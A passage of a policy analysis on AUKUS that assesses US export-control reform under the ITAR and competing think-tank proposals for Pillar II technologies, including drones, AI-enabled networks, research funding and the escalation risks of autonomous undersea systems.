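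Australian officials promised that these controls would expire after "months, not decades". For a joint product, that could leave the United States in sole control once the Australian restrictions lapsed. The Technology Council of Australia feared that commercial firms would face heavier rules than their American competitors, because the United States splits military and dual-use goods between two departments, while Australia controls both under one law. The government had not yet issued detailed guidance when *AUKUS enablers?* appeared, so Greenwalt and Corben could only describe a risk.

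### The exemption in use

By the end of 2025, more than 700 Australian and British organisations had become authorised users. The US State Department checked three months of licence requests for the two countries against the ETL and found that the list would exclude about 18 per cent of them. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days, compared with an average of just under 40 days for all countries before the reforms.

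The 18 per cent isn't directly comparable with Greenwalt and Corben's 30 per cent, though it looks much better. One is a share of requests and the other a share of trade, and the governments shortened the draft list before the exemption took effect. Neither figure is weighted by how much each item matters to Pillar II, so a request for a common spare part counts as much as one for a hypersonic engine.

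The same figure suggests that companies were underusing the exemption. If the three months fell after September 2024, as the fast processing implies, more than 80 per cent of the requests were for items that the ETL did not exclude. Some recipients had probably not enrolled, and some exports would have exceeded the exemption's value limits, but other companies may have stuck to the procedure they knew. Officials seem to have suspected that some companies were applying out of habit. In February 2026 Australia and the United States exchanged letters encouraging companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026). The letters did not change the law. The best measure of the exemption's use would be a count of transfers under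 it, but the State Department's final rule does not give one.

Corben said in July 2025 that matters had "improved somewhat", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says*. But he called the ETL "an exemption from the exemption" and said it still covered many of the most relevant technologies. He wanted the three countries to exempt more items and coordinate their lists, and accepted that Australia had work to do on its own.

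The House of Commons Defence Committee heard similar doubts that September. Committee member Fred Thomas said officials were proud of the reforms but companies told him, "There may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything." Gaston, who was about to publish her own paper with the Centre, called the reforms "really significant" but said the lack of mutually recognised security clearances was holding them back. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said political uncertainty in Washington was making foreign companies more careful to avoid the ITAR, and that "ITAR-free" had become a selling point in Europe (Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS-ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears*). Kaushal's evidence supports the Centre's argument about incentives, while Gaston's suggests that companies would still face a serious obstacle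 even if the ETL were much shorter.

The final rule did not change the text of the ETL. The State Department promised to review the list every year for the first five years and publish any changes. It also added an exemption for moving equipment to support the three countries' armed forces on deployment.

Changes elsewhere in the ITAR have eased controls on undersea drones. In August 2025 the US State Department (2025) added a licence exemption for some activities involving them. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the department announced in September 2026 that it would narrow controls on certain uncrewed underwater vehicles from 19 October. The second change amended the Munitions List, which determines what the ITAR covers, so it can help companies regardless of the ETL.

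Australia and Britain may soon have less of an advantage over other allies. In November 2026 the State Department previewed a general licence that would let trusted allied governments receive specified defence items without case-by-case approval. Fleet White, the assistant secretary responsible, said on 3 December that he expected the department to start issuing these licences the following month, and compared the plan for South Korea to the AUKUS exemption (The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026)).

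### Did the Centre change the law?

Michael Green, chief executive of the United States Studies Centre, wrote in the foreword to *AUKUS enablers?* that the Centre's staff had briefed the leaders of all three countries on *Breaking the barriers* before important meetings. He said the report had also influenced debates in Congress and informed the July 2024 findings of the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, which Congress had set up. Green was promoting his own institution's work, and he gave no names or dates for the briefings or the debates.

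The researchers' proposals can be compared with what the governments did:

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Blanket exemption for Australia and Britain (2023) | Congress required comparable controls first and allowed exclusions |
| Standing permission for trusted companies to trade existing American technology (2023) | The AUKUS exemption does much of this, with value limits and a bar on making significant military equipment abroad |
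| Allied control of technology that is mainly Australian or British (2023) | The State Department kept control of re-exports |
| A *de minimis* threshold for American help (2023) | The final rule contains none |
| Joint vetting of authorised users (2024) | American companies still need only US registration |
| A presumption of sharing for some MTCR technology (2024) | The State Department removed some ETL entries but refused to narrow the main one further |

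The closest match is the standing permission for trusted companies, but the idea wasn't new. The 2007 treaties had also relied on an approved community, and Greenwalt and Corben say the reforms resemble changes the Pentagon sought in the 1990s. Their more original proposals, on the taint and the origin of technology, had little effect on the rules.

The timing fits Green's claim about Congress, since the three Republican bills followed the May 2023 report and addressed its main complaint. But Australian and British officials and companies were lobbying for the same changes, and the bills' central idea was an exemption like Canada's, which George W. Bush's administration had already requested.

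Others have made similar criticisms. In 2024 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed "a fundamentally flawed mindset" for poor cooperation with allies and warned that the burden of ITAR compliance would fall hardest on start-ups. A month after the exemption took effect, two senior House Republicans were still warning that American limits on arms exports could hinder competition with China (Robertson, 2024, *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*). These criticisms make the Centre's diagnosis more credible, but they don't show that the Centre persuaded anyone. Its researchers probably gave supporters of a broad exemption better arguments, but Congress left the broad exemption out of the final act.

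## Which technologies the Centre wants built, and by whom

Looser export rules are useful only if the three countries have something to build together. In 2022, a year before the Centre's main report on the ITAR, Jennifer Jackett argued in its report *Laying the foundations for AUKUS* that the six Pillar II technologies would matter more than Australia's nuclear-powered submarines and would arrive much sooner.

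Jackett's own evidence supports this better for some technologies than for others. She found a wide range of proven systems in AI, cyber, undersea equipment and electronic warfare, but hypersonic weapons were still prototypes. Quantum technology was mostly basic research, and she expected its uses to emerge over the next decade and beyond, so much of it may not arrive before the submarines. She also noted that progress in one field helps the others. AI, for example, can sort through the sounds picked up by sonobuoys, which are floating sensors that listen for submarines. In July 2025 the AUKUS countries used AI for this on an Australian patrol aircraft for the first time, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026).

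Jackett thought Australia was good at research but bad at turning it into products. The country ranked in the world's top five for highly cited AI research, but filed only 14 AI patents per million people, compared with an OECD average of 38. In quantum technology, 14 Australian companies had raised more than A$125 million in two years, but some of the largest Australian-founded firms, such as PsiQuantum, were in North America. Almost half of Australia's cyber companies exported, but the country was short about 25,000 cyber workers. Defence also struggled to turn the research it funded into products. Over six years, its main innovation fund and that fund's predecessor had supported projects worth about A$441 million, and only about 7 per cent had produced something for the armed forces to acquire.

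She proposed secure research precincts where officials, academics and companies could work together, and a three-country visa so that the partners would share scarce specialists instead of poaching them. She argued that Australia could not lead in everything, so it should build on its strengths in quantum computing, robotics and computer vision, and buy or adapt its partners' technology in other fields. Her examples of American technology worth adopting included Anduril's large undersea drone, which became the Ghost Shark. A year later, Greenwalt and Corben cited the same drone as Australian engineering that had avoided American rules.

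Jackett did not rank the six technologies, because doing so required comparing all three countries' industries, which she left for later work. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, she still thought that cooperation between Australian government and industry needed a change of culture.

### The complaint that Pillar II lacks focus

The governments didn't rank the technologies either. Almost four years after the AUKUS announcement, Pillar II was "failing in its mission", according to an article the United States Studies Centre republished. The governments had chosen technologies before deciding which military problems to solve, and had then added more. Australia had set up a submarine agency with more than 550 employees for Pillar I, while Britain's defence ministry had replaced its entire Pillar II team. It took three years to decide that money for Pillar II would come out of existing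 programmes.

The article also predicts that the earliest major product of AUKUS might be the British and American submarines due to begin rotating through Australia in 2027, although Pillar II's technologies were supposed to come first. The comparison is a little unfair, since those submarines already exist and Australia won't own them.

As a remedy, the article proposed concentrating on one to three large programmes, using technology that one of the militaries was already close to buying. The three governments would pay for the programmes from a shared fund. Basic research would continue separately, and Japan, South Korea, Canada and New Zealand could join that research.

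Many people agree that Pillar II is too broad. Abraham Denmark, who helped to establish AUKUS in the Biden administration, and Charles Edel called its technology areas "too broad and unfocused", according to *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused, it may become just a pile* in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). There is much less agreement on what to keep. The Business Council of Australia's *Australia’s AUKUS Pillar II Opportunity* (2025) proposed a test site for AI, a demonstration of secure quantum communications and an AI system that imitates cyber attackers. Two months later the Centre published a different list, mostly drones, battlefield networks and logistics.

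David Nockels, who leads the Australian side of Pillar II, told the Australian Department of Defence's webinar in June 2026 that the claim that nothing had been delivered "could not be further from the truth", and that much of the work was classified. Describing the work he could discuss, he said that during 2025 the partners flew hypersonic test vehicles, compared quantum clocks and operated a large British undersea drone in British waters from a control centre in Australia. They also tried out about 30 industry products in an exercise off Australia's east coast.

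The list is respectable, but nearly everything on it is a test, and the critics wanted equipment in service. Dean, Soulard and Williams had already complained in their brief for the United States Studies Centre that direct action under Pillar II amounted to "exercises and science experiments rather than capability development". When Mayo and Corben, who had both recently published on Pillar II, discussed it on the Centre's podcast in February 2026, the president had ordered "full steam ahead" on the submarines, but there was little public information about what the Trump administration's review of AUKUS had decided on Pillar II.

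### Mayo's three projects

Mayo tries to turn the general call for focus into specific projects in *Impact and effort*, her January 2026 brief for the United States Studies Centre. She borrows a method from product development, in which a company rates each idea by its likely impact and the effort it would take, then starts with those that combine high impact with low effort. Mayo considers a project high impact if it addresses a problem that the three militaries would probably face in an Indo-Pacific war. She considers it lower effort if the technology already exists or has a high technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven systems).

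China has built up its forces so quickly that the AUKUS countries can't expect to match it ship for ship or missile for missile. Mayo quotes Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defence, who calls uncrewed systems with AI "the only way we buy back mass" within four or five years. Mayo therefore proposes an AUKUS version of Replicator, a Pentagon programme from the Biden years that aimed to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. It would begin with swarming, in which many drones coordinate their movements. Australian and British factories would add to American production, and some of the drones would be made closer to where the fighting might be.

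Another area is command, since jamming, cyber attacks and attacks on satellites could cut allied forces off from one another when they have only seconds to make decisions. The United States wants a network that lets its forces and its allies share what their sensors detect. US Indo-Pacific Command has a version called the Joint Fires Network, which uses AI to combine battlefield data and help choose targets. Australia and Britain had already taken part in an exercise where the Americans demonstrated it. Mayo suggests trying it in Maritime Big Play, the partners' series of naval exercises with autonomous systems.

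The remaining problem Mayo raises is how to supply forces under attack, or "contested logistics". In 1991 an American planning tool called DART used AI to compare ways of moving forces to the Gulf, and helped tanks and heavy artillery reach Saudi Arabia three weeks early. Mayo also cites a RAND Europe report on using uncrewed vehicles for the last stretch of a delivery, so that fewer crews have to make the trip. She wants logistics to be the theme of the next AUKUS innovation challenge, a competition for companies and researchers, after earlier rounds on electronic warfare and undersea systems. The uncrewed deliveries are more relevant to contested logistics than DART, which shows that AI can plan shipments well but not that it can get them past an enemy trying to sink them.

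Mayo considers only AI and autonomy, and says governments should keep working on the other areas. The United States Studies Centre's press release for her brief goes further in its headline, *AI and autonomy should take pole position for AUKUS Pillar II*. Her brief can't support that ranking, because she doesn't compare AI with quantum technology, cyber or anything else.

The bigger weakness is how Mayo measures effort. Even a drone that works perfectly can still need a factory, a buyer, trained operators and export approval for its parts. She acknowledges that the countries would have to adapt their purchasing systems and that an AUKUS Replicator could strain American industry, but she gives no cost, production schedule or score for any of the three projects. Without these, her method can't distinguish a project that would take years of spending, such as buying thousands of drones, from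 one that might take a few months of planning, such as testing a network in an exercise that is happening anyway.

Two of the projects also depend on American programmes, and Mayo writes surprisingly little about how well those programmes were going. She describes Replicator by its target of thousands of drones, without saying how many the Pentagon had received. She writes that the Joint Fires Network "is expected to be operational in 2025", although her brief came out in January 2026. She also argues that the Trump administration continued Replicator's themes in a drone memorandum and a purchasing strategy in 2025. That may be true, but an AUKUS version would need Replicator's contracts and production lines, which can end even if its themes continue.

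### Companies, universities and British research

Mayo looked at who might do this work in a 2024 report for the United States Studies Centre, *Expanding the National Security Innovation Base*. Commercial companies lead in 11 of the 14 technologies that the Pentagon considers critical, but many have good business reasons to avoid defence. Different branches of the military ask for their own versions of a product, so nobody orders enough to bring the price down. A US contract can take up to three years to arrive after a company first appears in a draft budget, while start-ups usually have to raise money every 12 to 18 months. Australia's defence innovation agency, the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, prefers companies to pay half the cost of a project. Export controls add to the burden, especially for small firms.

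Mayo's most useful remedy is for the governments to buy together. Her model is Blue sUAS, an American programme that pools government demand for small commercial drones. If the AUKUS countries agreed on common requirements, a company could sell one product to three militaries. She also proposes a joint investment fund, modelled on NATO's, and a shared pool of proposals with extra staff to assess them. The fund could keep a start-up in business while it waited for a contract, but it wouldn't help much if no military wanted the product.

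In their February 2026 brief for the United States Studies Centre, Dean, Soulard and Williams argue for Australia's universities, which do 36 per cent of the country's research and development and 87 per cent of its basic research. No Australian research institution had won an AUKUS innovation challenge by then. Dean, Soulard and Williams mainly blame a research system that is short of money and split among more than a dozen government portfolios. Australia spends 1.68 per cent of its national income on research and development, compared with an OECD average of 2.73 per cent. Defence research is also difficult for academics because they need publications for promotion, which secret work rarely provides, and because security clearances are generally open only to citizens, while many academics come from overseas.

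Dean, Soulard and Williams want the government to coordinate research centrally and raise spending on it to the OECD average. By their estimate, that would take another A$25.4 billion a year from government and business combined, which is far too much for Pillar II alone to justify. Their much cheaper proposal is to revive AUSMURI, a closed programme that let Australian universities join Pentagon-funded research teams. Australia put in A$25 million over nine years and the United States matched it. They call the programme "proven" but don't name any military equipment that came out of it. Reviving it still seems worthwhile, because the sum is small and the American half is still running. But it pays for early research, so it wouldn't produce the quick results Mayo wants.

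Gaston finds similar problems in Britain, where the research base is larger. The country produces 12 per cent of the world's most highly cited papers, and its universities are particularly strong in undersea robotics, AI and quantum navigation. She describes obstacles in security clearances, compliance and academic culture, but considers funding the most important. The main public research funder is meant to cover 80 per cent of a project's full cost. Universities cover much of the rest with fees from international students, including Chinese students, and about a quarter of British university research on AI involves a Chinese partner. Gaston suggests that Washington might one day demand that such partnerships end in AUKUS fields, which would hurt the universities' finances as well as their research.

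Her main remedy is to earmark several years of public research money for AUKUS technologies, in a form that could continue as a British programme if AUKUS collapsed. She would also give AUKUS a special purchasing channel that allows more risk, like the one Britain uses to supply Ukraine. One of her success stories is the American company IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics, a British quantum start-up, in a deal worth more than US$1 billion. The sale is excellent for the founders and perhaps for the alliance, but it is also an example of the drift to America that Jackett had worried about in Australia.

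Most of these proposals would set money aside for AUKUS, but Australia has chosen not to. Its chief defence scientist, Tanya Monro, said in 2024 that there was "no pot of gold at the end of the rainbow" for researchers who put an AUKUS label on their work. According to Nockels, the Australian Department of Defence took this approach because innovation programmes often fail when they operate apart from the rest of defence, whereas a project in the main equipment budget has an owner who wants the result. He has a point, since a separate fund could pay for prototypes that no service ever buys. But a project inside a national budget has to compete with national priorities, and a university or start-up can't easily see what Pillar II will pay for. A small fund that required a military customer from the start might address both concerns.

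### The undersea drone project

The governments eventually chose as their flagship the signature project of May 2026. According to the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), it will develop payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery from 2027. Payloads are what a drone carries to do its job, such as sensors, navigation equipment or weapons. The project also covers common control systems and shared standards, so that one country's payload will work on another's drone.

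In the first phase, each country develops its own payloads, focusing on a different kind of military effect, and the others can buy them. Joint development and production come later. In June the partners were still deciding which payloads to include. According to the Australian Department of Defence, Australia planned to start with equipment it was already considering for its own forces, from companies it already worked with. Through the maritime innovation challenge, three Australian companies won contracts worth more than A$6 million for technology that will help the partners' undersea drones work together.

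The choice fits some of the Centre's advice, because it is a single, visible project that starts with technology that is nearly ready. But its purposes are still very broad. The US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting* lists seabed protection, surveillance, strikes, logistics, mine countermeasures, electronic warfare and several other missions. Unless the final list of payloads is short, the project could repeat the old problem of too many priorities.

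The project follows Mayo's specific proposals less closely. It is about drone payloads, and the governments haven't promised thousands of drones to carry them. The governments mention common control systems but not the Joint Fires Network, and they list logistics as one use among many rather than making it the theme of a new challenge. Australia will pay from its existing defence budget, not from a joint fund. There is no evidence that the Centre's advice led to the parts of the project that resemble it. Mayo's brief for the Centre noted that people already expected an announcement soon.

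The phases also matter for the Centre's argument about export controls. Early deliveries could succeed even if the ITAR still discourages joint design, because countries can develop payloads separately and sell one another the finished products without sharing much design work. The later phase will be a better test of whether the ITAR still discourages joint design. Nockels said companies had used the licence-free arrangements for more than A$460 million of exports from Australia to Britain and the United States, but he still called the Excluded Technologies List a barrier.

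### Choosing by scenario, and the risk of escalation

In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), published on 3 December, ASPI fellow Bryce Barros proposed a different way to choose projects. The partners would begin with a shared military problem and agree on what their forces need to be able to do. They would then check whether existing or planned equipment, different tactics or better links between their forces could meet that need. They would use experiments and new technology only for the remaining gaps. The partners would develop scenarios together, according to Newsroom America's *ASPI Report Calls for Common Decision Framework to Improve AUKUS Pillar 2* (2026).

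Mayo also starts from military problems, but she has already decided that the answer will involve AI and autonomy. Under Barros's process, the answer might be to stockpile more fuel or change how ships communicate. He would judge Pillar II by how well equipment performs against the agreed need and how long it takes to reach the first users, which is a better test than counting demonstrations. Getting three governments to agree on the scenarios is difficult because they would have to discuss which wars they might fight together. They made a start in September 2024 by agreeing on four shared operational problems, including logistics under attack. That agreement didn't quickly produce a project, so Barros's process would also need deadlines.

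Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, worries more about what the drones might do once they are in the water. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, he describes an autonomous system that misreads a signal in contested waters and provokes a response before any human can step in. Afterwards, neither side may be able to tell whether the act was deliberate, accidental or a software fault. Joint projects add to the risk because the three countries certify autonomous systems differently and may not share all their classified data, so the same payload could behave differently depending on who operates it. Developers may also update its AI faster than anyone can test it.

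Mako gives no example of such an incident, and he calls the payloads "AI-enabled", a term the official announcement doesn't use. The danger depends heavily on the payload. A drone that maps the seabed is much less likely to start a fight than one that carries a weapon. But the announcement includes strike missions, so the concern is reasonable. Drones are also harder to supervise underwater than in the air, because radio signals barely travel through seawater.

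He wants the partners to agree on when a drone may act without direct human oversight and how they would communicate after an incident. He also wants Australia to write its own rules on human control, have independent reviewers check high-risk systems before they enter service, and encourage countries in the region to report accidents. These measures would be cheaper to build in now than to add after 2027. Mayo's brief recommends drone swarms and faster targeting but does not discuss escalation. The governments promise common control systems in their fact sheet but do not specify when a human must be in control.
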